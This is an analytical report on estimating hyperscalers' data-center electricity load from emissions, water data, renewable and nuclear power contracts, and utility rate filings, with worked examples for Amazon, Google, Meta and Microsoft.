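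The water estimate is more likely to be wrong, because there is a known mismatch between its two inputs and it came out high in both tests. The emissions estimate uses a guessed factor, but the guess would have to be far off to explain the difference between the two estimates.

Amazon does not publish how much of its electricity goes to data centers. Assuming everything else used 5 to 10 TWh, the data centers used 52 to 68 TWh, an average of 6.0 to 7.7 GW. Dividing by the PUE gives an IT load of 5.2 to 6.8 GW, which is below the 7.2 GW capacity count even with leased and colocation sites included. This load is also consistent with the water data if colocation sites withdraw 0.3 to 0.55 liters per kilowatt-hour, which is more than Amazon's own sites withdraw but less than the industry average.

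The range could still be a little low. Ernst & Young lists co-located equipment within Amazon's electricity use but does not specify who accounts for the electricity used to cool it. If Amazon counts that electricity under Scope 3, as Google does, its Scope 2 figure omits perhaps 3 to 6 TWh.

Amazon's market-based emissions, 3.74 million tonnes in 2025, would give a much worse estimate. Dividing them by 0.35 yields 11 TWh, about a sixth of the location-based result. A better emission factor would not fix this, because the figure leaves out emissions from power that Amazon covers with contracts and certificates. The trend is also a poor guide to electricity use. Market-based emissions fell by half between 2019 and 2023, from 5.50 to 2.76 million tonnes, while the company expanded. They rose 34 percent in 2025, which Axios shortens to a "34% increase in electricity", and a reader could easily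 mistake that for growth in consumption.

### When the load is in someone else's accounts

Both methods need at least one good total, and many companies disclose less than Amazon does. Seven of the twenty largest data-center operators publish no WUE, according to *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a white paper funded by AWS, so the water method cannot be used for them. For Google, the researchers calculated WUE from the company's water and electricity use, so using that WUE to estimate Google's electricity would only return the number they started with.

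Another reason Oracle's electricity use is hard to estimate is that it rents large sites from developers and then rents out the computing. At the campus in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe built the buildings, Oracle leases them and OpenAI uses the servers. A company-wide electricity or emissions total from Oracle cannot by itself show how much of such a campus it includes. Oracle's fiscal year also ends in May, so its annual figures and those of a landlord that reports by calendar year cover different 12-month periods.

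Suppose the servers at a leased site draw 100 MW and the whole site draws 120 MW. A landlord that pays the utility and counts all the electricity would report 120 MW of load. A tenant following Google's practice would report 100 MW and put the emissions from the other 20 MW in Scope 3. The AI developer that rents the servers would report no electricity and would at most include the emissions among its purchased services. If the landlord and the tenant each decide that the other controls the site, neither reports the power as its own.

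An estimator has to find out who leases the site and who pays the utility before using anyone's annual total. A landlord's total usually combines many tenants, so it gives only an upper limit on any one tenant's load there. If the site has a single tenant, the landlord's total can be better evidence than anything the tenant publishes. Amazon also relies on reports from site operators, most of them annual, for its water data at colocation sites, according to its *AWS Customer Water Withdrawals Methodology* (2026).

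Electricity use is even harder to estimate for AI developers that rent from a cloud company. Amazon says its customers Anthropic and OpenAI run their most demanding AI work on its infrastructure. The 21.82 million tonnes includes the emissions from whatever electricity they use there, but Amazon's published totals don't show either company's share.

The customers themselves can get a better figure. AWS gives each one an annual estimate of the water withdrawn on its behalf, by region. According to the methodology, Amazon first divides a region's water among its server racks in proportion to their planned power draw, then among cloud services and customers according to use. In Amazon's example, a region uses 500 cubic meters of water, its racks have a planned draw of 1,000 kilovolt-amperes (roughly kilowatts), and one customer is assigned 37.5 cubic meters. That is 7.5 percent of the water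 and, because the split follows power, about 7.5 percent of the planned draw, or 75 kilovolt-amperes.

An inspector who had the customer's statement, the region's total water use and the region's total planned draw could estimate an AI developer's load without knowing the WUE. An outside analyst can't do this because the statement and the planned draw are not public. The estimate would be rough, because planned draw is Amazon's expectation for periods of peak use, not a meter reading, and because Amazon allocates water by revenue for services without racks of their own. In a region that uses almost no water, the customer's figure may be too small to be useful.

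## What renewable power purchase agreements say about load

Amazon does not publish its electricity use, but it publishes the capacity of its renewable energy projects by country. Google, Meta and Microsoft also advertise their purchases. Converting a contract into average output takes one multiplication, but the total for each company is far above what it uses. The gap varies so much between companies that contracts are a weak basis for estimating load, and even weaker evidence of where that load is.

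### How the parties strike a deal, and what they publish

A wind or solar PPA is usually for a plant that has not been built yet. The developer and the buyer negotiate the terms below, and outsiders learn only some of them.

| Term | What the parties settle | What outsiders usually learn |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Who owns the plant, who buys, and whether a utility stands between them | The names |
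| Volume | All of the plant's output or a share of it | Capacity in MW, seldom the expected MWh |
| Length | How many years the buyer pays | Often the number of years |
| Start | The date of commercial operation and the penalties for delay | A year or quarter, which may slip |
| Settlement | A price for delivered power, or payments of the difference from the market price | Almost never the price, and not always whether the deal is virtual |
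| Certificates | Who receives them | Seldom stated, though the buyer normally does |

Volume is the easiest term to misread, because the buyer may take only part of a plant, and an estimator needs the buyer's share. Google's *Environmental Report 2025* (2025) lists the company's share as 43 MW of the Golden Hills wind farm in California and 92 MW of the Norther offshore wind farm in Belgium. In July 2026 Google agreed to buy the output of the first two phases of Steel River, a solar and battery project in Arkansas. S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026) gives the project's solar capacity as about 2.5 GW once all phases are complete, so using that figure would overstate Google's contract.

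Most of this information comes from press releases rather than securities filings. US rules require listed companies to file contracts that are material to their business, but let them redact the price. A single solar contract can be material to a small developer but is hardly ever material to Google or Amazon.

Trackers such as S&P Global and BloombergNEF collect the announcements in databases for subscribers. Their totals depend heavily on what they count. S&P Global's *Hyperscalers continue to dominate corporate renewables contracts in 2025* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft signed 16.8 GW of renewable contracts in 2025. Lenoir and Wilson (2026), also writing for S&P Global, count 19.4 GW of wind and solar in roughly the 12 months to February 2026, 10 GW more outside the US, and another 10 GW of deals with no stated technology, most of it probably wind and solar. The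 total is about 39 GW. The 16.8 GW figure may cover only the US, but the article does not specify.

### Converting contracted capacity to average output

The conversion is:

average output = contracted capacity × capacity factor

Google's agreements with the French energy company TotalEnergies are a good example because both the capacity and the expected energy are public. Rallies' *Alphabet Secures 15-Year Solar PPA for 1 GW* describes two 15-year contracts for 1 GW of solar in Texas, which will supply 28 TWh in total.

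28 TWh ÷ 15 years ≈ 1.87 TWh a year

1,870,000 MWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 213 MW

The capacity factor is therefore about 21 percent, so a gigawatt of solar generates as much electricity in a year as a data center drawing 213 MW on average would use. At Google's PUE of 1.09, about 195 MW of that would reach the computing equipment. The 213 MW is the load the contract could cover on paper over a year, not the size of any particular data center, which would also need other power at night.

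Most announcements don't give expected energy output, so the estimator has to assume a capacity factor. For solar, 20 to 30 percent is a reasonable range, which means 1 GW of capacity has an average output of 200 to 300 MW. Part of that range comes from how developers state capacity. Some give the rating of the panels and others give the limit of the grid connection, which is lower, so the same plant has a lower capacity factor when the panel rating is used. Onshore wind farms often reach 30 to 40 percent. Batteries count as zero, since they only store electricity and lose some of it.

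Calculating a capacity factor also reveals reporting errors. Amazon reports that its rooftop solar projects have a capacity of 42 MW and generate 454,000 MWh a year. That is an average output of 52 MW, which exceeds the reported capacity, so at least one of the figures is wrong.

Comparisons with household use can mislead as well. Brandt equates Google's contracts for nearly 35 GW with the consumption of over 28 million US homes, while Amazon equates its 42 GW with that of 13 million. The figures differ mainly because Google assumes, in a footnote, that all 35 GW would run at full power every hour of the year. At a capacity factor of 35 percent, Google's contracts would supply about 10 million homes.

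### Comparing the portfolios with the companies' load

Amazon's exact total is 41,670 MW, including two nuclear projects whose share Amazon does not give. Its figure of 131 TWh a year appears to be the expected output of the whole portfolio, built and unbuilt. Amazon says the portfolio could power 13 million homes "once fully operational", and 131 TWh divided among them is about 10,100 kWh per home, close to the US average of 10,791 kWh that Google uses. An output of 131 TWh a year is an average of 15.0 GW, which is a capacity factor of 36 percent.

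The emissions method puts Amazon's electricity use at 62 to 73 TWh in 2025, or an average of 7.1 to 8.3 GW. The full portfolio would therefore produce roughly twice what the company uses.

Google does not publish an expected output for its portfolio, but two of its statements allow an estimate of the capacity factor:

- In 2024 it signed for over 8 GW, which it expected to generate nearly four times as much electricity as its load had grown that year. Its data centers' use grew by about 6.5 TWh, so the new contracts would yield around 26 TWh, a capacity factor of 37 percent.
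- Brandt compared the 12 GW signed in 2025 with the electricity use of Greece, about 48 TWh. That implies 46 percent, which seems high given that solar is the largest part of Google's portfolio. The comparison may simply be loose.

At capacity factors of 30 to 37 percent, 35 GW of contracts would produce an average of 10.5 to 13 GW. Google's whole operation used an average of about 5.0 GW in 2025, so the contracts would produce roughly 2.1 to 2.6 times its load.

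The ratio of contracts to load differs between companies, so an estimator cannot calculate load by dividing every company's contracts by the same number. The table uses the latest total for each company, including the 34.7 GW that S&P Global (2025) gives for Microsoft at the end of September 2025.

| Company | Contracted clean energy | Average load | GW contracted per GW of load |
|---|---|---|---|
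| Amazon | 42 GW | 7.1–8.3 GW (estimate) | 5–6 |
| Google | 35 GW | 5.0 GW | 7 |
| Microsoft | 34.7 GW | 4.2 GW | 8 |
| Meta | over 30 GW | 2.8 GW | 11 |

Dividing Amazon's 42 GW by Google's ratio gives a load of 6.0 GW, and dividing it by Meta's gives 3.8 GW. Both are below the range estimated from emissions, the second by about half. Multiplying the 42 GW by a capacity factor instead gives a figure about twice too high.

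A mistake in units can hide the gap between contracted capacity and load. Lenoir and Wilson compare 135 GW of contracts held by the four companies with the combined electricity use of Google, Meta and Microsoft, which they give as 80.8 GW for 2024. The companies' own reports add up to about 80 TWh, so the figure must be in TWh, which makes the average load of the three 9.2 GW.

### Why the contracts exceed the load

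Unbuilt plants account for most of the gap. Amazon says the projects in its table are at various stages of development and construction. At a capacity factor of 37 percent, Google would have needed about 13 GW of running plants to cover all 43.6 TWh it used in 2025. It may have needed less, because Google, like Amazon, counts the renewable power already in local grids toward its 100 percent match. By this estimate, well over half of Google's 35 GW was either not yet running or not needed for the match.

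Companies also deliberately contract for power before they need it. Google describes its contracts as a way to stay ahead of its growing energy use. It also has reason to sign early, since Caileen Gamache, a lawyer who negotiates these contracts, told S&P Global that demand from data centers has made this largely a sellers' market.

Some of the contracted electricity, though probably not much, covers uses other than data centers. In 2024 Google assigned just over 140 MW of generation to its offices, out of a portfolio of more than 22 GW. It also wants to offer its chip suppliers clean energy from a 1 GW solar partnership in Taiwan, and ESG Dive reports that Google uses certificates to cover part of its supply chain's electricity emissions. Amazon matches the electricity that Echo speakers, Fire TV and Ring devices use in customers' homes, which isn't on Amazon's own meters.

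Google's total also includes some agreements that may never produce anything, because it counts everything the company has signed since 2010. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) warns in a footnote that generation may differ from the contracted amounts because of project changes, terminations and performance. According to the same footnote, the total includes storage agreements, which add GW but no MWh, and deals in which Google receives only certificates.

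A company's PPA portfolio is not a reliable upper limit on its load, because companies can also reach a 100 percent match with green tariffs from their utilities and with unbundled certificates, which they buy separately from any power. A company that relied mainly on certificates could have a large load and hardly any PPAs.

### Contracts as evidence of location

The locations of Amazon's power contracts appear to be a poor guide to the locations of its data centers. Amazon lists 3,922 MW of contracts in Spain, more than in any other country except the US. If its data centers were spread in proportion to its contracts, Spain would have 9.4 percent of the 7.2 GW of self-built IT capacity that 451 Research counts, or about 680 MW. S&P Global puts 86 percent of that capacity in the US, which leaves 1.0 GW for the rest of the world. Spain would have two-thirds of that, leaving a third for Britain,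 Germany, India, Australia and every other country. Ireland, with 352 MW of contracts, would have about 60 MW.

The locations of the contracted plants depend more on sun, wind and willing sellers than on where the data centers are. S&P Global found that solar makes up most of Amazon's renewable capacity in Spain, while wind makes up 99 percent of it in Germany. Texas has about 35 percent of the US solar and wind capacity that S&P Global tracks for Amazon, slightly more than Ohio, California, Virginia and Indiana combined, although Amazon's largest data-center region is in Northern Virginia. Amazon aims to buy renewable power on the grids where it uses electricity, but it buys certificates from elsewhere when it decides that this is not feasible. The settlement of a virtual PPA does not require the plant to be near the load.

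For Google it is possible to measure how well contracts match load on each grid. The company calculates, hour by hour, how much of its data centers' electricity comes from carbon-free plants, and it separates the plants it has contracted from those already supplying the grid. These are some of the results for 2024:

| Grid | Covered by Google's contracts | Covered by carbon-free power already on the grid |
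|---|---|---|
| Texas (ERCOT) | 91% | 3% |
| Mid-Atlantic US (PJM) | 36% | 26% |
| Pacific Northwest (Bonneville) | 0% | 87% |
| Germany | 8% | 60% |
| Ireland | 5% | 42% |
| Singapore | 0% | 4% |

An analyst who looked only at contracts would find Google's load in Texas but miss it in Oregon and Singapore. Bonneville's grid in Oregon is already mostly carbon-free, so Google gains little by adding contracts there, and Singapore has hardly any land for wind or solar farms. A lack of contracts in a region is therefore no evidence that a company has no data centers there.

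An estimator can still use the table to set an upper limit on load in places where coverage is high. Google doesn't count generation beyond what its data centers use in the same hour, so its load cannot exceed the output of its contracted plants divided by the share of load they cover. If the Texas plants had produced 9.1 TWh for Google in 2024, for example, its load there could have been at most 10 TWh, an average of 1.1 GW. The estimator also needs each plant's actual generation, which the US government publishes for most large plants, and Google's share of it. The limit applies only to data centers that Google owns and operates.

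Some announcements identify the data center. S&P Global's February article lists a Google contract with the utility Xcel for up to 1.9 GW of wind, solar and storage to support a data center in Minnesota, and one with Entergy Arkansas for 600 MW of solar and 350 MW of batteries to supply a development there. When the local utility is a party and the announcement names a site, the contract is good evidence that Google plans a load in that utility's territory, but poor evidence of the load's size, because the site will also draw other power from the grid.

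### Contracts as evidence of timing

Three years of data from Google are too few to show that growth in its power contracts reliably comes before growth in load, or the reverse. Google contracted for about 4 GW in 2023, over 8 GW in 2024 and over 12 GW in 2025. Its data centers' electricity use grew 27 percent in 2024 and about 38 percent in 2025, so contracting doubled the year before load growth sped up. But contracting rose again by half in 2025, while load was growing, and both could reflect the same expansion.

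The amounts contracted also do not rise in proportion to electricity use. Brandt reports that Google signed agreements for eight times as much power in 2025 as in 2019. Over the same period, its electricity use grew to three and a half times the earlier level, according to Trellis' *Google’s AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* (2026).

The delay between signing a contract and starting the plant varies too much for the signing date to show when the plant will start. Brandt reports in *Read Google's 10th annual Environmental Report* that more than 25 projects started up in 2024, some of which Google had contracted as far back as 2019. The TotalEnergies solar farms should take only about a year from the start of construction in the second quarter of 2026 to operation in early 2027. Some of Google's nuclear and geothermal contracts start between 2028 and the 2030s. A plant's start date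 also doesn't show when the data center will open, because the data center can open earlier on grid power or later than planned.

Plants starting operation match Google's load growth much better than new contracts do. The projects that started in 2024 had a combined capacity of 2.5 GW. At capacity factors of 30 to 37 percent, they would produce 6.6 to 8.1 TWh in a full year, and Google's data centers used about 6.5 TWh more in 2024 than in 2023. This is only one year of data, but the similarity makes sense because a company that promises to match its use every year has to add generation at roughly the pace its load grows. For the same reason, newly operating plants are evidence of current growth and give little advance notice of future growth.

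The 12 GW that Google contracted for in 2025 would produce an average of 4.4 to 5.5 GW at capacity factors of 37 to 46 percent, about as much as all of its data centers drew that year. If Google signed those contracts mainly to cover new load, it expected to roughly double its consumption at some point. But tax policy may also explain the timing. Lenoir and Wilson note that US tax credits for wind and solar will phase out in 2027 under a law passed in July 2025, which would have given a buyer reason to sign sooner even if its data-center plans had not changed.

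### What could loosen or tighten the link

In December 2025 Google agreed to buy the data-center and energy development business of Intersect Power, a US developer, for $4.75 billion in cash plus debt, and it completed the purchase in the first half of 2026. S&P Global describes a pipeline of several gigawatts and plans for energy parks, where data centers stand beside their own generation and avoid waiting for a grid connection. Google does not need an outside seller to supply itself, so some future capacity may never appear as a PPA, and a count of contracts would then understate what Google is building. However, a plant at an energy park would be much better evidence of where the load is than a solar farm in another state.

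Google's reports should show whether this happens. On-site generation supplied only 0.02 TWh in 2025, about 0.05 percent of the company's electricity, and New Project Media expects that share to rise after the purchase. Adding technology companies' direct investments to their PPAs could also count some projects twice. By 2024, Google had agreed to invest in projects expected to provide about 6 GW, and it is also buying power from some of them, including a 1.5 GW group of solar projects in the Mid-Atlantic region.

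Hourly matching would tie contracts more closely to load, because a company could no longer count a solar farm's surplus at noon in June against a data center's use on a December night. Google has begun buying certificates that record the hour and place of generation, but Trellis reports that the supply is limited. On an hourly basis, carbon-free power covered 65 percent of the electricity Google's data centers used in 2025. New Project Media describes Google's 100 percent match as hourly, but that figure is annual. Hourly matching can also widen the gap between contracted capacity and load, because a company may need extra plants to cover hours of weak wind or sun.

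If companies drop their climate targets, renewable PPAs could quickly become weaker evidence of data-center load. Microsoft has already stopped buying some short-term certificates, and Meta is reconsidering its climate goal. A company that gave up annual matching could add a data center without signing a new PPA, and its ratio of contracts to load would fall for reasons unrelated to computing. In an S&P Global assessment that Lenoir and Wilson cite, 35 percent of the companies with data centers had no net-zero commitment. A short list of renewable contracts is weak evidence that these companies have small loads.

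Gamache has seen a marked increase in PPAs for fossil-fuel power and thinks it may lead to more virtual PPAs, as companies buy certificates to offset the fuel they burn. The renewable total would then still grow with load, but the wind or solar farm could be far from the data center. If the company buys no certificates, even a large campus running on gas adds nothing to any of the clean-energy totals.

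## What nuclear power purchase agreements add

Nuclear News' *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* (2026) reports a 93 percent capacity factor for Constellation, the largest US nuclear company. At that rate, a gigawatt of nuclear capacity produces about 930 MW on average, compared with about 213 MW for a gigawatt of solar under Google's Texas contracts. An estimator can therefore treat the MW in a nuclear contract as close to the average load it could supply. Reactors also run through the night, as data centers do.

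Clean-energy totals in GW do not show this difference. In S&P Global's *Nuclear bolsters top US hyperscalers' clean energy portfolio, now over 84 GW* (2025), nuclear's share of the US capacity contracted by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft rises from zero in February 2024 to 14.2 percent in May 2025, when solar's share is 63 percent and wind's is 21 percent. At capacity factors of 93 percent for nuclear, 25 percent for solar and 35 percent for wind, nuclear would produce about 36 percent of the three sources' combined electricity.

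Sellers also publish more about nuclear contracts, because a single one can greatly affect the plant owner's finances. Talen Energy, which owns most of the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, expects long-term contracts to bring in about half its margin by 2032, mainly because of Amazon. Talen Energy's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice that US-listed companies file about important events, listed how many MW the company expected to supply in particular years. Buyers of solar power seldom publish such figures.

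### How Amazon's first deal at Susquehanna failed

In March 2024 Talen announced that it had sold Amazon a data center campus next to the Susquehanna plant for $650 million. The campus could take up to 960 MW behind the meter. An existing agreement allowed 300 MW of load there. PJM, the regional grid operator, asked FERC to let it raise that limit to 480 MW, with room for later growth to 960 MW.

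The utilities AEP and Exelon objected that large customers connected in this way could avoid costs that other grid users pay. According to Power Magazine's *Talen, Amazon Launch $18B Nuclear PPA*, FERC rejected the change 2-1 in November 2024, finding that PJM had not justified departing from its usual transmission rules. S&P Global reports that FERC also denied Talen a rehearing in April 2025.

Talen and Amazon then restructured the deal instead of continuing the dispute. Under the contract Talen announced on 11 June 2025, the plant sends its power to the grid, Talen sells electricity to Amazon as a retail supplier, and the local utility, PPL, delivers it. The contracted supply rises to 1,920 MW by 2032 at the latest, and the contract runs through 2042. Talen planned to keep supplying 300 MW behind the meter until spring 2026, when it expected the campus to switch to the grid.

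The new contract is twice the size of the old campus plan, but it is weaker evidence of where the load will be, because Amazon can use the power at any of its sites in Pennsylvania. The contract also needs no FERC approval, so the campus could grow further without another public case that gives exact figures for one site. Under the new terms, though, Amazon gave up an option to limit the campus and the contract to 480 MW, which suggests that it was confident of needing the power.

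### What 1,920 MW in stages implies

Talen published quantities for 2025, 2026, 2029 and 2032. The table's figures for the other years are estimates based on steady growth between those dates. The last column is the quantity divided by Amazon's PUE of 1.14, assuming Amazon draws the full amount all year.

| Year | Contract quantity (MW) | Basis | Implied IT load (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 120 | Talen | 110 |
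| 2026 | 240 | Talen | 210 |
| 2027 | 440–560 | Interpolated | 390–490 |
| 2028 | 640–880 | Interpolated | 560–770 |
| 2029 | 840–1,200 | Talen | 740–1,050 |
| 2030 | 1,120–1,440 | Interpolated | 980–1,260 |
| 2031 | 1,400–1,680 | Interpolated | 1,230–1,470 |
| 2032 | 1,680–1,920 | Talen | 1,470–1,680 |

After 2026, the power under Amazon's contract with Talen grows by 200 to 320 MW a year. Meta's young sites in Georgia, Utah and Alabama each added 25 to 48 MW a year. An AI campus may well grow faster than those did, but the schedule is easier to explain if Amazon is building several campuses at once, which is how Talen's executives described the plan to investors. Amazon has named Salem Township, where the Susquehanna plant is, and Falls Township as the locations of its first new Pennsylvania campuses. If the Susquehanna campus stops at the 960 MW of the original plan, half of the power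 in the full contract has to go to other sites.

In January 2025, PJM expected data centers and other large customers to add a little over 1,800 MW of peak demand in PPL's entire zone by 2034. Amazon alone would exceed that if it used all 1,920 MW there. This also suggests that Amazon plans to use some of the power in other zones, unless the forecast is out of date.

Some load already exists at Susquehanna. In an earnings call transcribed in Statementdog's *Talen Energy Corp (TLN) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, Talen's management told investors that the site "has been electrified". This confirms the location and approximate date, but not whether Amazon was drawing 120 MW or much less.

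The lower figures for 2029 and 2032 are minimum commitments, and it is tempting to treat them as a floor under the load. But Amazon can fall short if it pays Talen the difference between the contract price and the market price. Suppose it drew 500 MW in 2029 instead of the minimum 840 MW, and the market price was $35 per MWh below the contract price:

340 MW × 8,760 hours × $35 ≈ $104 million

That is a modest sum for a company that plans to spend at least $20 billion on data centers in the state, and the contract caps the payments. Load could also exceed the upper figures, because a campus on the grid can buy power from other suppliers.

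The output of the Susquehanna nuclear plant cannot be used to check how much power the data-center campus draws, because the plant's output can halve while the campus's load stays the same. The plant has two units with a combined capacity of 2,476 MW, of which Talen owns 90 percent. When one unit shuts for refueling, Talen's share of the other is about 1,110 MW, well below the full contract quantity, and Talen's other power plants can make up the difference.

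Talen's revenue might be a better check on Amazon's load. Talen expects up to $1.4 billion a year if Amazon takes the full quantity, or $83 per MWh. If Talen reported half that revenue from Amazon in some later year, the average load would be around 960 MW, or less if part of the money was compensation for a shortfall.

So we can estimate from the contract that Amazon plans to have about 1 GW of load in Pennsylvania in 2029 and nearly 2 GW in 2032. The 2032 figure is a quarter to a third of what all of Amazon's data centers probably drew in 2025. We can only guess how much of that load will be at Susquehanna.

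### Comanche Peak and other unnamed buyers

The power company Vistra first disclosed Amazon's other large contract with an existing plant without naming Amazon. On 29 September 2025, Vistra reported to US securities regulators that it had sold 1,200 MW from its Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas for 20 years to a buyer it described only as a "large, investment-grade company". Delivery would begin in the last quarter of 2027 and reach the full amount by 2032.

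The Sunday Guardian reported that Andrew Weisel, an analyst at Scotiabank, thought the missing buyer's name suggested that the buyer might not be a data center. According to World Nuclear News' *Amazon and Meta agreements boost Vistra nuclear plants*, Vistra's chief executive, Jim Burke, told investors on 26 February 2026 that the buyer, Amazon, would site a facility to use the 1,200 MW, with first power in 2027.

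For five months, outsiders could know the size and timing of a very large new load but not whose it was. To avoid counting the 1,200 MW twice, anyone listing deals also had to notice that the September contract and Amazon's February contract were the same.

Weisel's doubt proved wrong, but it was reasonable. Constellation announced about 920 MW of new nuclear contracts in August 2026 and named only one customer, Walmart, which is buying 176 MW mainly for a distribution center in Illinois. The other 744 MW could be for data centers, and some of it could appear again in a later announcement that names the buyer.

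Government agencies also buy nuclear power. Constellation has a 10-year contract to supply over 13 US agencies with more than 1 million MWh a year, a combined average of at least 114 MW. This total does not help find a government data center, because it covers the electricity use of so many agencies.

### Contracts that supply a whole grid

Google's October 2026 agreement with Constellation is nearly twice the size of Amazon's with Talen, but it is much harder to place. BNN Bloomberg's *Google enters massive 3.6-GW power deal with Constellation Energy* (2026) gives the total as 3,590 MW, all in PJM. World Nuclear News' *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026) breaks it into two parts:

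- 890 MW of new capacity for 20 years, from uprates, which are equipment upgrades that raise a reactor's output. Constellation plans them at 11 reactors in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey, the first by 2028.
- 2,700 MW from Constellation's existing plants in PJM for 15 years. Constellation also owns gas, wind and solar plants, so this part may not be entirely nuclear.

At a 93 percent capacity factor, the whole agreement would yield about 3.3 GW, or some 70 percent of the load of all Google's data centers in 2025. Some of this power will go to existing data centers, so the agreement does not imply 3.3 GW of new ones in PJM. In 2024, carbon-free power covered only 62 percent of Google's load there hour by hour. Google wants to close that gap, and nuclear power is particularly useful for this because it is available at night.

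Microsoft's contract at Three Mile Island is also meant for load across PJM. Constellation is restarting Unit 1, which closed in 2019, as the Crane Clean Energy Center. In its September 2024 announcement, Constellation describes the purchase as a way to "help match" the power Microsoft's PJM data centers use with carbon-free energy. According to Constellation (2025), the plant has a capacity of 835 MW. It would produce about 6.8 TWh a year, a little over twice what Microsoft's data centers around Boydton, Virginia, used in fiscal year 2025. Microsoft's existing data centers could therefore account for a good part of the output.

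S&P Global cites estimates of over $100 per MWh for Microsoft's nuclear PPA, against about $60 for an average renewable PPA. A buyer that only wanted cheap certificates would be unlikely to pay that much. But a company with a climate target has reason to pay more for carbon-free power at night whether or not its load is growing.

Meta has bought the most nuclear power relative to its size. Constellation (2025) announced a 20-year contract with Meta for 1,121 MW from the Clinton plant in Illinois, in support of Meta's "clean energy goals and operations in the region". Meta's Illinois data center, in DeKalb, used an average of 43 MW in 2024. In January 2026 Meta signed with Vistra for another 2,609 MW in Ohio and Pennsylvania. Together the two contracts would supply about 3.5 GW on average, more than the 2.8 GW that Meta used in 2025.

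Meta clearly expects to grow, and it has named New Albany, Ohio, as one place where it will. According to Dallas Innovates' *Meta Strikes Deal With Irving’s Vistra to Purchase Nuclear Power*, Meta said the deals would deliver power to the grids that support its operations, including its Prometheus AI campus in New Albany. The statement doesn't specify how many MW are for that campus. Burke says the Vistra plants will run as they do today, supplying the grid for all customers.

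A buyer of this kind of supply does not have to use the electricity. It may want a fixed price as protection against rising market prices, or certificates to count against consumption elsewhere, and it may resell power it does not need. An estimator who suspects a wholesale resale can check the reseller's quarterly reports to FERC, where the sale should appear.

Oracle's agreement in Wisconsin could prove more informative than its size suggests, because Oracle's electricity use is otherwise hard to find. In October 2026 the company announced that it would take some of the output of the Point Beach nuclear plant in Wisconsin, where it is developing a campus at Port Washington. The state's utility regulator has to approve the agreement.

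### New output, old output and what the dates mean

About three-quarters of the capacity in the seven contracts below comes from plants that were already running. (For Duane Arnold, a closed plant in Iowa that NextEra Energy is restarting under an October 2025 agreement with Google, the table gives the plant's full capacity, which is the most Google could take.)

| Buyer and plant | Already on the grid (MW) | New or restarted (MW) | Power starts |
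|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Susquehanna | 1,920 | 0 | 2025, in stages to 2032 |
| Amazon, Comanche Peak | 1,200 | 0 | Late 2027, in stages to 2032 |
| Google, Constellation in PJM | 2,700 | 890 | First uprate by 2028 |
| Google, Duane Arnold | 0 | 615 | 2029 |
| Microsoft, Three Mile Island | 0 | 835 | Second half of 2027 |
| Meta, Clinton | 1,091 | 30 | June 2027 |
| Meta, Vistra plants | 2,176 | 433 | December 2026, in stages to 2034 |

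If a plant is already running, the parties can choose a start date that suits the buyer. The power delivered under both Amazon contracts grows over several years, as demand from a set of data centers would. Talen's chief executive, Mark McFarland, said in February 2026 that a customer signing for 1 GW that year would not receive power until 2028. The Comanche Peak contract has about the same delay between signing and first delivery, so two years is a fair first guess for a contract tied to a new site.

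The delivery dates in Meta's contracts, by contrast, match when the plants' owners will have power to sell or need new income, so they are poor evidence of when Meta will open buildings. Vistra expects to start delivering Perry's existing capacity all at once in December 2026 and Davis-Besse's a year later, whereas data centers add load gradually. The later stages, from 2031 to 2034, follow Vistra's program of uprates. The June 2027 start at Clinton coincides with the end of an Illinois subsidy for the plant.

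For restarts and uprates, the start date depends on engineering and regulators. Constellation first planned to restart Three Mile Island in 2028 and now expects to do so in the second half of 2027. The schedule for Microsoft's data centers did not necessarily move up by a year too.

### Reactors that do not exist yet

Meta advertises up to 6.6 GW of nuclear power by 2035. The total includes the 2,609 MW from Vistra, most of which is already on the grid. The remaining 4 GW would come from reactors that TerraPower and Oklo have yet to build. Oklo's campus in Pike County, Ohio, may start as early as 2030, according to World Nuclear News' *Meta announces 'landmark' agreements for new nuclear*.

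Google and Amazon made similar deals in October 2024. Google agreed to buy up to 500 MW by 2035 from reactors designed by Kairos Power, and Amazon invested in X-energy, aiming to bring more than 5 GW online by 2039. None of the four developers had a commercial power reactor in operation when it signed. The last two large reactors completed in the US, at Vogtle in Georgia, started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. They used a design that was already running in China.

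An estimator should leave these contracts out of any load estimate for the next few years. They show that the companies expect to need a great deal of power in the 2030s, but a data center due in 2028 will have to run on something else. Amazon and Talen are also exploring small reactors in Pennsylvania. McFarland expects the reactors in 11 to 15 years, with gas meeting the need until then, and he told investors that Talen was not committing capital.

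## Utility contracts, rate cases and on-site power plants

Nuclear contracts often become public because the seller's shareholders want to know about them. A utility's plans to build gas plants for a data center usually become public because its other customers might have to pay for them. The utility recovers the cost of a new plant from everyone it serves, so most states require a commission's approval first.

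The process usually starts once the utility and the large customer have signed, or nearly signed, a supply contract. The utility applies to build the plants and power lines, and it files the contract as evidence that it needs them. The commission then opens a case file, called a docket. Consumer groups, environmental groups and big industrial customers can join the case as intervenors. They can send the utility written questions, file testimony from their own experts and cross-examine its witnesses. The commissioners then vote. Once the plants are running, the utility adds their cost to its rates, either in a rate case (a proceeding that sets what customers pay) or through a formula the commission has already approved.

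The opponents' testimony is often the best place for an estimator to start, because their experts must explain the utility's plan to criticize it.

### Meta's campus in Louisiana

Entergy Louisiana has applied twice to build gas plants for Hyperion, the data-center campus Meta is building in Richland Parish, in northeastern Louisiana. The Louisiana Public Service Commission approved the first three plants by 4 votes to 1 in August 2025 and plans to vote on seven more on 16 December 2026. *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that opponents have asked a judge to stop the December vote.

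The table draws mainly on the *Direct Testimony* of two experts for the opponents, Kunkel (2025) and Burgess (2026). "Blank" means the public version omits the figure because of a confidentiality claim. Load factor is the average load as a share of the peak.

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Customer named in the filings | Laidley LLC | Evest LLC |
| New gas plants | 3, totaling 2,262 MW | 7, totaling about 5,280 MW |
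| Target dates for the plants | December 2028 to December 2029 | March 2030 to June 2031 |
| Contract term | 15 years, with up to three 5-year extensions | 20 years |
| Minimum charges | Purpose public, amount blank | Purpose public, amount blank |
| Maximum demand | Blank, but later public | Blank |
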